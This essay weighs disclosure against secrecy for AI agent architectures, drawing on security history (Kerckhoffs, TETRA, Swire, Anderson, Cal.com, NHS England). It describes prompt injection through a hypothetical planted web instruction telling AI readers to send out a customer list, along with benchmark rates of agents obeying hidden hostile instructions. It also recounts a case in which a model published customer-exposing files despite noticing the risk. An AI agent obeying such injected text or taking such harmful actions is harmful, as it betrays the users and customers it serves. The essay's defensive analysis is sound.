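# Disclosing AI agent architecture versus keeping it secret for security

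## The parts of an AI agent system and who might be told about them

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a file store or an email account, with limited human direction. The agent's language model only produces text. Other software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and ends the run. A company that sells an agent sells a scaffold along with one or more models.

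Auditors, customers and lawmakers ask developers to describe these parts. Developers answer that some of the details would help attackers or competitors. The architecture is a collection of different facts, and a good reason for hiding one may not apply to another. People on both sides still tend to speak of it as one thing that a company either shows or hides.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an employee at a chemical distributor asks the company's AI office assistant to find out why a solvent shipment to a customer in Leeds is late and to write to the customer with a new delivery date.

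The request first reaches a router, a program that chooses which model will handle it (engineers call this model routing). The router sends this request to a more capable, more expensive model, but it would send a question about the canteen menu to a cheap, fast one. The employee sees the same chat window either way.

The capable model serves as the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among helpers and combines their results. Before the orchestrator generates any text, the scaffold assembles its input. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. The scaffold then adds descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the employee's message.

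The assistant gives half of the job to a research subagent, a model instance with its own instructions and tools. The subagent can only search the web and read the company's order files. It opens the haulier's tracking page, the order record and a safety sheet for the solvent. Anyone can write a web page, and the model takes in the page and its own instructions as one stream of text. If somebody has planted an instruction on the tracking page for any AI reader to send out the customer list, the subagent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

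An email subagent then drafts the message. Permission rules, which list what each part of the system may do, determine whether the draft is sent. At this company, the system can email colleagues immediately, needs the employee's approval to email outsiders, and may not attach files from the finance folder.

A safeguard classifier, a separate model that flags requests or outputs it scores as dangerous, also reads the draft. Suppose it gives the draft 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the draft mentions a solvent. The developer has set the threshold at 0.8, so the message passes. If the score were above the threshold, the scaffold could refuse the request or use a fallback, which means routing the request to a less capable model. Finally, the scaffold logs in to the mail server with a stored password and sends the message.

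Real systems vary considerably around this pattern. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects and found recurring design choices in five areas: subagents, context handling, tools, safety mechanisms and orchestration. Some projects run a single agent, while others run a hierarchy of agents. Many partly isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, but few have rigorous audit mechanisms. Buyers therefore learn little about a product's parts from seeing the word "agent" on its product page.

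The buyer also can't tell from it where the rules are implemented. The ban on finance attachments could be program code that blocks the action whatever the model produces, or it could be a sentence in the email subagent's system prompt. Pirch and colleagues point out that written security guidance works only through the model, so text that arrives later can override it. Both versions of the assistant would look the same to the employee and behave the same until someone attacked them.

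### The same model in a different scaffold

An outsider might know which model powers the office assistant and have read that model's test results. To test whether this is enough to judge an agent, several groups have held the model fixed and changed the parts of the system around it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. For two of the benchmarks, it compares a scaffold built for that particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software.

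A larger gap appeared in December 2025 on CORE-Bench Hard, the paper-reproduction test, in which an agent must get a paper's code running and then answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42% with the same change. The leaderboard's table, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each score. With 45 tasks in the test, the drop for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks, but the rise for Opus 4.5 is sixteen, which is hard to attribute to chance. The team was unsure of the cause and suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

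The gaps in safety scores can be as wide as those in ability scores. For *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 test cases, each pairing an ordinary job with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent would read while working, such as a message or a setup guide. They ran every case three times. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the hostile instruction in 54.7% of runs inside a scaffold called OpenClaw, 23.8% inside Hermes and 12.6% inside Nanobot. It finished the ordinary job in more than 92% of runs in all three, so the lower figures do not come from an agent that was unable to complete tasks. A second model graded the runs, and its verdicts on attack success agreed with mechanical checks 89.7% of the time in a sample of 360. Errors on that scale cannot account for the 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

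Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, went further to separate safety from incompetence. They wrote 212 coding tasks, each containing a trap, and a harmless twin of each task. They counted a task only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, and they classed it as unsafe if any of four runs on the trapped version did the damage. Programs checked files and logs to verify the damage. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in a minimal scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, although it passed 96.2% of the twins in both. Other models' harm rates varied much less across scaffolds. Kimi-K3's stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% across five. Feng and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code with their approval steps switched off, so the rates would probably be lower with those protections on.

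One of their transcripts suggests how a scaffold can have this effect. The Codex system prompt instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In the test, a user wanted a company's internal support files opened to anonymous download. Kimi-K3 noted in its reasoning that the change would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. It then cited the approval setting and the instruction to work autonomously, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, the same model stopped. Two runs cannot show how often the wording changes the outcome. Still, an auditor who had only the model's name and a full diagram of the scaffold could not have foreseen this risk, because the relevant instruction was in the text of the prompt.

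On average, though, the effect can be small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. A scaffold that ran the model in a loop with simple tools lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, as did one that added a critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes within 2 points as equivalent to none. A scaffold that split each question among several workers lowered the score by 7.3 points, but the workers rarely saw the multiple-choice options, so some of that drop may be a measurement artefact. Choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for choice of benchmark. Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. With the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting flattery fell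 by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gringras mostly tested answers to questions, whereas *HarnessRisk* and *V3AST-Bench* tested agents that could change files and send data. Permissions and standing instructions have more actions to affect in such agents. These two papers are the closer match to the office assistant.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks cannot be used to compare models unless whoever reports them also discloses the scaffold. Some of their evidence is weak because it comes from a vendor's leaderboard, where adding one search subagent reversed the order of two models. The narrower point that a safety result applies to a model in a particular scaffold seems secure. If a developer publishes the result but withholds the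 scaffold, outsiders cannot tell which product it describes.

### Kinds of detail and kinds of audience

These points don't settle how much of the scaffold a developer should describe. The details vary in how useful they are to honest readers and to attackers.

| Kind of detail | In the office assistant | Use to an honest reader | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a part exists | A classifier checks outgoing mail | Knows what to ask about | Slight, and often easy to guess |
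| How the parts connect | The research subagent cannot send mail; the email subagent can | Can trace whether planted text could reach the outbox | Shows which route is worth trying |
| Prompts and source code | The email subagent's instructions; the code behind the permission rules | Can see whether a rule is in code or only in words | Can hunt for mistakes without touching the running system |
| Detection thresholds | The classifier acts at 0.8 | Can judge, with test data, how much it misses | Shows how much will pass without an alarm |
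| Passwords and keys | The mail server password | None | Immediate entry |

Whether to disclose a detail depends as much on who would be told as on the detail itself. Attackers and rivals can read anything a developer makes public, and the developer can't make it secret again. The AI Agent Index surveys what agent developers disclose to the public.

Customers need to know less. The chemicals company must decide which folders the assistant can access, so it needs to know how the parts connect and what the permission rules allow. A contract can require the company to keep this information confidential. But a successful product has thousands of customers, and a document shared with all of them will probably not stay private for long.

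Vetted evaluators are outside testers to whom a developer gives confidential access, meaning that they can see material it does not publish. They can examine prompts, code and thresholds and test whether the safeguards work. Everyone else has to rely on the evaluators' summary, often after redaction, in which passages are removed before wider release. Unlike evaluators, regulators can be given legal power to demand the material and punish false answers, but sharing it with them also creates another place from which it can leak.

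A developer should not give keys to any of the four groups. For the other parts, it can tell different groups different amounts without contradicting itself. For example, it could tell the public that the classifier exists but show the threshold only to evaluators.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Developers have three separate reasons to withhold such details, and a single phrase like "security and competitive concerns" can cover all of them.

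The reason for secrecy that most people think of is hindering attackers. It is a much stronger reason to keep a detail from the public than from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. To judge whether it applies to a particular detail, we can ask which attack the detail would make easier. It is easy to name one for the threshold of 0.8, but difficult to think of one for the bare fact that the assistant has an email subagent, since the product sends email.

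Companies protect trade secrets from rivals, who may be law-abiding. One model nearly doubled its CORE-Bench score with a change of scaffold, which gives a sense of the money at stake. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* argues that companies that train models can also tune them to their own scaffolds, which gives them an advantage over independent firms that build on those models. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold details from a regulator, which doesn't compete with the company, although the details could leak. It is a stronger reason to withhold them from a customer who also builds agents.

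The remaining reason for secrecy is to slow the spread of know-how that speeds AI development. A developer might hold back a method for coordinating research agents because anyone who copied it could build stronger AI sooner, whether or not they competed for the same customers. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which automated changes to the scaffold alone raised one model's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Such an improvement fits in a text file, and a reader can use it without a new training run. On this reasoning, even a friendly, careful reader is a risk, because they could take what they learned to their next employer.

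The reasons for secrecy can apply to the same component. For example, the orchestrator's prompt in the office assistant could interest a thief, a rival and a laboratory trying to automate its own research. But the reasons call for different remedies. Better defences weaken the case for hiding the prompt from attackers, but they do not protect a trade secret. A confidentiality contract may satisfy a company worried about rivals while doing little to address the worry about know-how.

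### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced the argument about attackers long before AI agents existed, and they usually answer it with Kerckhoffs' principle. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) lists six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy" without harm, in the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". In its modern form, it holds that a cryptosystem's security must rest on the choice of its keys alone, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

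Kerckhoffs applied the word "secret" to the tables, codebooks and machines, and explicitly excluded the key because correspondents could memorise it and change it. He reasoned that if a system needs secrecy and many people carry it, any battle in which one of them takes part may expose it, even without a traitor. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, each easy to replace.

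By that standard, the mail server password is a good secret, since an administrator can change it in minutes. The way the assistant's parts connect is a poor secret, because thousands of customers can observe pieces of it and changing it means rebuilding the product.

The principle requires that a system stay secure even if its design is published. A designer who has met that requirement may still keep the design private, as an added layer of protection. Suppose that only a sentence in the email subagent's prompt keeps finance files from leaving the company. Then hiding the prompt is most of the defence, and the defence fails if the prompt leaks. Relying on attackers' ignorance of a design in this way is called security through obscurity. If program code blocks the attachment, a leaked prompt does much less harm, and keeping it private only gives an attacker more work. But secrecy also keeps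 out people who would have found a flaw and reported it. Software security has a long record of evidence on whether the extra protection is worth that loss.

The principle fits a safeguard classifier badly, because a classifier has nothing like a cipher's key, which holds all of the cipher's security and can be replaced by its owner. A classifier makes mistakes on some inputs, and an attacker who has a copy can search for those mistakes in private for as long as necessary. The developer can quickly change the classifier's threshold, but most of the mistakes will remain until someone retrains the model. A developer who withholds the details of a classifier may therefore be relying partly on obscurity and still have no better design available. That is harder to criticise than hiding a prompt whose rules should have been enforced in code.

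## What software security learned from secret ciphers and published flaws

### The secret ciphers in police radios

Police officers, ambulance crews, railway staff and soldiers in more than 100 countries use a radio system called TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. ETSI published the standard but not the encryption algorithms that protect the radio signal. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them, as the journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Other people who relied on the radios had to trust that the ciphers were strong.

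At least one of TETRA's ciphers did not meet Kerckhoffs's principle. In 2021 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, took apart a Motorola radio to examine its algorithms, according to Computer Weekly. They carried out the first public analysis of the ciphers and found five vulnerabilities, which Midnight Blue named TETRA:BURST.

The most immediately damaging flaw is in a cipher called TEA1. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* explains that the algorithm cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and an ordinary laptop found the right one in about a minute. At the same speed, searching all the 80-bit keys would take more than 500 million years. Someone with the key can transmit as well as listen. Some industrial sites use TETRA to send instructions to machines, so an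 intruder could send harmful ones.

Midnight Blue calls the shortened key a backdoor. If the weakness was deliberate, its designers knew about it from the start, and manufacturers who read the algorithm under the confidentiality agreement could have noticed it. Foreign intelligence services could buy a handset as easily as three researchers could, and they had decades to do it. The Hacker News' *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reported no conclusive evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. That is only slightly reassuring, because victims cannot detect someone recording their radio traffic and decrypting it later.

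The public learned of the weakness 28 years after ETSI standardised the system. Midnight Blue acquired the radio in 2021 and reported its findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that December, so overcoming the technical obstacle took some months of skilled work. For the rest of the delay, secrecy mainly held back people who had no strong reason to take a radio apart, including most academic cryptographers, and kept buyers from reading the results they would have published. Secrecy probably also kept out some unskilled criminals, which is a real benefit, though nobody can say how large.

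According to Dark Reading, ETSI first pushed back against the findings and then reversed course. Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that in November 2023 ETSI announced it would publish all seven TETRA ciphers, the four original ones and three newer ones. ETSI (2023) explained that secret algorithms were common practice in the early 1990s, and that outside scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and fix flaws before widespread deployment. The original ciphers were already in wide use by the time of the announcement.

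Outside cryptographers have since begun analysing the other algorithms. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, for example, examines TEA3, the cipher for police and military users outside Europe. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that Midnight Blue later found weaknesses in the end-to-end encryption that some users add on top of the standard ciphers. The researchers considered this work urgent because users treat end-to-end encryption as a remedy for the 2023 flaws. Some organisations that responded sensibly to those flaws may therefore now rely on another weak component.

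### When a hidden defence works

Armies have always relied on secrecy, often with success, even though it served TETRA badly. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, wanted to explain how programmers could believe that there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers believed that "loose lips sink ships". His paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The names in this table are Swire's, and most of the examples are additions.

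| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain much |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain: the street address of a bank | Open source: the code of a widely used program |
| Attackers gain much | Military: the positions of booby traps | Information sharing: a warning about a new flaw, passed between banks |

The hard part is estimating what attackers gain. Swire's answer depends on how closely each new attack resembles a first attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, works through the example of a pit dug in the path to a house and covered with leaves.

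A hidden pit works very well against a trespasser who has never heard of it. It works less well against repeated attacks, because someone who has fallen in once will avoid it the next time. Defences also differ in how much each attack reveals. Once someone falls into the pit, its location is obvious, whereas a burglar can walk past a hidden camera every night and never learn where it is. Attackers may also share what they learn. A trespasser at the bottom of the pit may still radio friends, who can post its location on the internet. Finally, the owner may be able to fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that what attackers have learned goes out of date.

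Suppose a hidden pit stops 90% of trespassers who don't know about it, and everyone knows about it after the first attempt. If only one trespasser ever comes, secrecy has a 90% chance of stopping them. If ten come in turn, secrecy can stop only the first, so on average it stops 0.9 out of ten, or 9%. With a thousand trespassers, it stops less than 0.1%. If the owner moves the pit after every attempt, secrecy stops 90% again.

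Mass-market software resembles the pit with a thousand trespassers. An attacker can buy one copy and test attacks on it at home, as often as necessary, without setting off an alarm. Failed attempts do the attacker little harm and provide useful information. A successful method can be published online the same day, and it works on other people's copies because they are all alike. The vendor can send out an update, but customers have to install it. TETRA handsets were in much the same position, and replacing a radio's cipher is harder than patching a desktop computer.

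Members of a security mailing list criticized the model when Swire posted it there. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected to one of Swire's examples because anyone can run a program as many times as an attack needs. Swire replied that this is not true when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. A hosted AI agent is this kind of software. Its developer can log suspicious requests, close accounts and rewrite a system prompt within hours, so its defenses are much easier to alter than those of a packaged program. But anyone who can open an account can probe the agent. A visible refusal also reveals something about the safeguard, while a monitor that silently flags the conversation for review gives the user no such signal. Swire's reasoning therefore allows more secrecy for hosted agents than for packaged software, mostly for silent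 monitoring.

In the same discussion, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Fitzgerald (2004) complained that Swire had made the two camps look more opposed than they are. Free-software advocates ask for disclosure of programs that people receive. Their best-known licence, the GNU General Public License, does not require anyone who modifies a program to disclose the changes unless they distribute it. So the open-source tradition gives less support than one might expect to demands that a company publish software that never leaves its own servers.

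The model also has no measured inputs. In an exchange with the security specialist Adam Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. The model can rank two defences as different as a pit and a word processor, but it is too imprecise for close cases.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Both attackers and defenders learn from an open design. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, considered what happens if they learn equally fast. He concluded that under ideal conditions it makes no difference in the long run whether a system is open or closed.

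Testers of a large program find the obvious bugs first, then take longer to find each new one. If bug number *i* shows up at an average rate E*ᵢ*, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours of random testing is *e* to the power −E*ᵢt*. That chance falls exponentially for any single bug, but a large program has many bugs with very different rates, and the rare ones take a long time to find. Together, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of roughly K/*t*, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was at the start. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the failure rate.

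If a closed program has K = 50 and has been tested for 10,000 hours, an attacker finds flaws at a rate of 50/10,000 = 0.005 an hour, or one every 200 hours. If the source code had instead been open throughout, and this made flaws λ times easier to find, the defenders' testing would also have been more effective. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With λ = 4, the defenders' 10,000 hours would equal 40,000 hours of testing without the source, and an attacker without the source would need 800 hours to find a flaw. But the attacker also has the source and searches four times as fast, so the time is again 200 hours. In symbols, λK/(λ*t*) = K/*t*. Anderson starts with an open system and closes it, but the λs cancel in the same way.

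The cancellation depends on both sides benefiting equally. If attackers speed up by a factor *a* and defenders by a factor *d*, the rate becomes *a*K/(*dt*), which can be much higher or lower than K/*t*.

| Situation | *a* | *d* | Hours of testing | Attacker's hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to both sides | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Open, and both sides read the code | 4 | 4 | 10,000 | 200 |
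| Open, but only attackers read the code | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Closed, but attackers extract the code | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Open, and volunteers double the testing | 4 | 4 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Closed, but the vendor's testers have the source | 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 800 |

Attackers may be the only people who read some open code. Anderson notes that testing is boring and that volunteers mostly fix failures that irritate them, so a dull component such as a smartcard driver may get less attention from volunteers than from an enemy government. Closed code that attackers extract gives the same bad figure. This is close to what happened with TETRA, where anybody willing to dismantle a handset could study ciphers that most honest experts never saw. AI tools that search for flaws can raise both *a* and *d*, though not necessarily by the same amount.

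On these numbers, a vendor does best if it shows the source to its own testers and keeps it from attackers. Anderson gives two reasons to doubt that this advantage lasts. First, a large product may have tens of thousands of outside testers without source access, and their total effort soon far exceeds the early work of a few dozen insiders. Second, evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. For example, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they worked hard to break the encryption.

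The K/*t* rule rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that vendors fix bugs as soon as somebody finds them, but a study cited by Anderson found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Another is that flaws are independent. The security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had received little outside attention for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks quickly followed because the first had shown people where to look, and the technology became largely ineffective.

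Rare bugs favour the attacker even when the average rates are equal. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of having found that bug first.

The argument also does not apply to every kind of secret. It requires a system with enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, such as an operating system. TEA1 seems to have been a different case, a cipher with one weakness built into it. No amount of random testing by radio users would have removed that weakness, but a competent reader of the algorithm could spot it.

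### Publishing a design and publishing a flaw

An argument for publishing a system's design is not also an argument for publishing an unpatched flaw in it. Readers of a design still have to search for flaws, whereas attackers can use a published flaw at once, and most defenders can do little until the vendor writes a fix. For the chemical distributor's office assistant, publishing the design would mean releasing a diagram that shows which subagent can send mail. Publishing a flaw would mean releasing a working prompt that makes the assistant send out the customer list.

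ETSI could not have published the design of TETRA's TEA1 cipher at any time without also revealing its flaw. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), which posted the recovered code, notes that the code clearly shows the weakness.

A researcher who finds a flaw can tell only the vendor, or can tell everyone immediately, which is called full disclosure. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, sometimes through a government agency, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. The delay is meant to give fixes a head start over attackers. However, without public pressure the vendor may not see the urgency, according to a research summary on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog.

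The promise of eventual publication is supposed to create that pressure. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2003), in *Crypto-Gram*, recalled that before researchers routinely published flaws, vendors would not spend the time and money to fix them. Anderson had similar experiences with vendors who shipped patches only when forced to, for instance by television coverage. A deadline does not always help, and one vendor spent its entire grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

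The TETRA researchers used coordinated disclosure. They told the Dutch authorities in December 2021, announced that the flaws existed on 24 July 2023 and released their paper on 9 August. A year and a half is a long time to go without telling police forces, but radio networks in over 100 countries also take time to change. Three months after the paper, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, proposed comparing such timetables by graphing danger against time and trying to make the area under the curve as small as possible. Danger rises when more people learn of a flaw, rises by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool that exploits it, and falls after a patch, though never to zero, because many computers stay unpatched. On this view, a short, severe spike can be better than years of low danger, depending on how high the danger is in each case and how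 long it lasts. Researchers have tried to measure both.

### What happened to patches and attacks

The evidence that disclosure makes vendors patch faster is less certain than Schneier's account suggests. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied records from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003 and concluded that it does. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, used the data they had made available to plot a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unpatched over time. The curve for public and private disclosures did not support the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching. But a raw curve is not conclusive, because researchers may go public specifically with the flaws that a vendor is slow to fix. Disclosure would then look ineffective even if it sped up every patch.

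The evidence on attacks is better. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used data from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had let the antivirus company Symantec log the programs they downloaded. The log covered about 300 million files, most of which nobody had classified as harmful when they arrived. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files that Symantec had since linked to particular flaws and checked when each one first appeared in the log. If a file appeared before the flaw it used was publicly disclosed, they had found what is called a zero-day attack.

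They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks ran for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure and averaged 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Until disclosure, the lack of public information protected the attackers, since users had no patch and antivirus programs had no description of the attack to match.

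After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Part of that rise may come from the method, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before the disclosure date and antivirus detections after it. That change could easily explain a doubling, but it would not easily explain an increase of several orders of magnitude. Their data also leave out most attacks through web pages and many narrowly targeted ones, and they had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. The study therefore gives good reason to believe that publishing a flaw attracts many new attackers. We cannot tell from it whether they did more damage than the few earlier attackers, who may have picked more valuable targets.

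*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* makes a fairer comparison, between flaws disclosed straight to the public and flaws reported to vendors first. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same under both methods, according to the LSE summary. Alerts record attempts rather than break-ins, and nobody assigned the flaws to the two groups at random. Still, the result suggests that telling vendors first matters most to organisations that are slow to patch. A firm that installs fixes within days might even prefer full disclosure, because the attacks end sooner.

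Many firms are slow to patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of data in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them for about nine months, and defenders were ahead for the other six. The timing of published exploit code could help either side. Attackers also pay attention to when flaws will be disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use from the flaw as they could.

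Researchers also disagree about whether finding flaws makes software safer. Anderson cites a study by Eric Rescorla, who examined the available bug databases and found that discovering flaws reduces the number left in a program very slowly. If so, disclosure and patching may do more harm than good, because a patched program is hardly any safer and an unpatched one becomes trivial to attack. Ozment and Schechter later studied a different dataset and concluded that disclosure does improve security, according to Bilge and Dumitras.

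All these measurements concern publishing flaws. There is much less evidence on publishing a whole design. Anderson suggested getting some by finding a program that has split into an open version and a closed one, and tracking how the reliability of each improves. Both versions would start with the same code and flaws, which would remove one of the main difficulties in comparing, say, Linux with Windows.

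## Cal.com and NHS England withdraw public code because of AI

Anderson had suggested studying a program that split into an open version and a closed one. In April 2026 the company Cal.com split its appointment-booking software this way. It had published the source code for five years, but it now keeps the code behind its own service private. At the end of that month NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, told its staff to make their published code private too, apart from approved exceptions. Both organisations said they did this because AI had become good at finding flaws in code it could read.

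### Cal.com closes its production code

Pumfleet announced the change in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, arguing that publishing the code had become increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet's reasoning was that exploiting a program used to take a skilled person a great deal of time, and people lack the "patience to find everything", but an AI model can scan a whole codebase systematically.

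Pumfleet says it would not have been enough for Cal.com to run the same scans itself and fix what they found, because the AI security products now on sale each turned up different flaws and the company could not establish what was secure. This is the strongest part of the case, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the company's scanners missed, and anyone with the source code can look for it on their own computer without Cal.com noticing. Without the code, the attacker has to probe Cal.com's own servers, and Swire's model allows more secrecy in that situation.

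The company could not take back the five years of code it had published. But according to Pumfleet, the production version had already diverged substantially from the public one, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and customer data. Old copies are a poor guide to those parts but more useful for understanding code the company has not changed.

Cal.com also released a public version, Cal.diy, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Its notice, reproduced in Mann's *Cal.diy*, recommends it only for "personal, non-production use". Attackers can still read Cal.diy, so by Pumfleet's reasoning the hobbyists who run it now face the risk that Cal.com wanted to avoid. Where the two versions share code, an attacker can also look for flaws in one and try them on the other.

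Pumfleet mentioned no attack on Cal.com and mainly cited a 27-year-old flaw in a BSD operating system, which AI found and turned into working attacks within hours. This weakens one argument for openness, since people could read the code for decades and still missed the flaw, but it doesn't show what the AI would have found without the source code. Closing the code also makes the product harder for rivals to copy, and outsiders can't check Pumfleet's statement that security was the "one simple reason" for the change.

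### NHS England makes its code private by default

Since 2017, UK public bodies have generally had to publish the code they develop, to cut costs and let outsiders improve it (Kobie, 2026, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*). NHS England kept its code on the website GitHub in repositories, folders that hold a program's files and their history.

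In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for defensive work. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit, used the model to find flaws in open-source software that the NHS relied on. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, warned NHS England that the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" but could seriously affect services the public used, according to HSJ (2026), a health service trade publication.

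NHS England's instruction, issued on 29 April, required all repositories to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and the organisation's Engineering Board would allow public access only for an "explicit and exceptional need".

Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports NHS England's argument that public repositories make it more likely that outsiders will learn things it didn't mean to reveal, including "architectural decisions" and how its systems are configured. NHS England thought this risk was greater now that AI models could take in code on a large scale and draw inferences from it.

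This concern is more persuasive than a worry about any single repository. Suppose one repository shows that a booking service accepts any request from the login service, another shows that the login service uses an outdated component, and a third shows where the patient records are. None of them reveals much alone. A person might need months to read hundreds of repositories and notice the connection, while an AI model might do it in an afternoon. The same could happen to a company that published each part of an AI agent separately and assumed nobody would combine them.

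NHS England also called the restriction temporary. An organisation can make a repository private in minutes, whereas repairing hundreds of them may take months, so a pause could be an easy form of protection during the repairs. Saif Abed, a health security consultant, told Digital Health News that the restriction was a sensible temporary step, and expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. Harbuz, whose warning had prompted the instruction, disagreed, saying that closing the code "will not improve security".

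### The government's contrary guidance

On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They did not name NHS England, but OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a commentary from a foundation that promotes open-source security, treats the guidance as a direct rebuttal.

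GDS and DSIT agreed that source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up analysis, and that AI may increase the benefit. But they judged this advantage "usually incremental" compared with whether a flaw exists and how fast the owner fixes it. Attackers can probe a running service or analyse a compiled program without source code, and defenders can use the same AI tools.

A hypothetical example shows why repair speed could matter more than hiding the code. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to develop an attack with the source code and 16 days without it. A team that repairs the flaw in 5 days is safe either way. A team that takes 30 days is exposed for 20 days if its code is public and 14 days if it is private. Hiding the code prevents the attack entirely only if the repair takes between 10 and 16 days.

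Everything depends on the size of that gap, though, and GDS and DSIT supported their view of it with "user research" and no figures.

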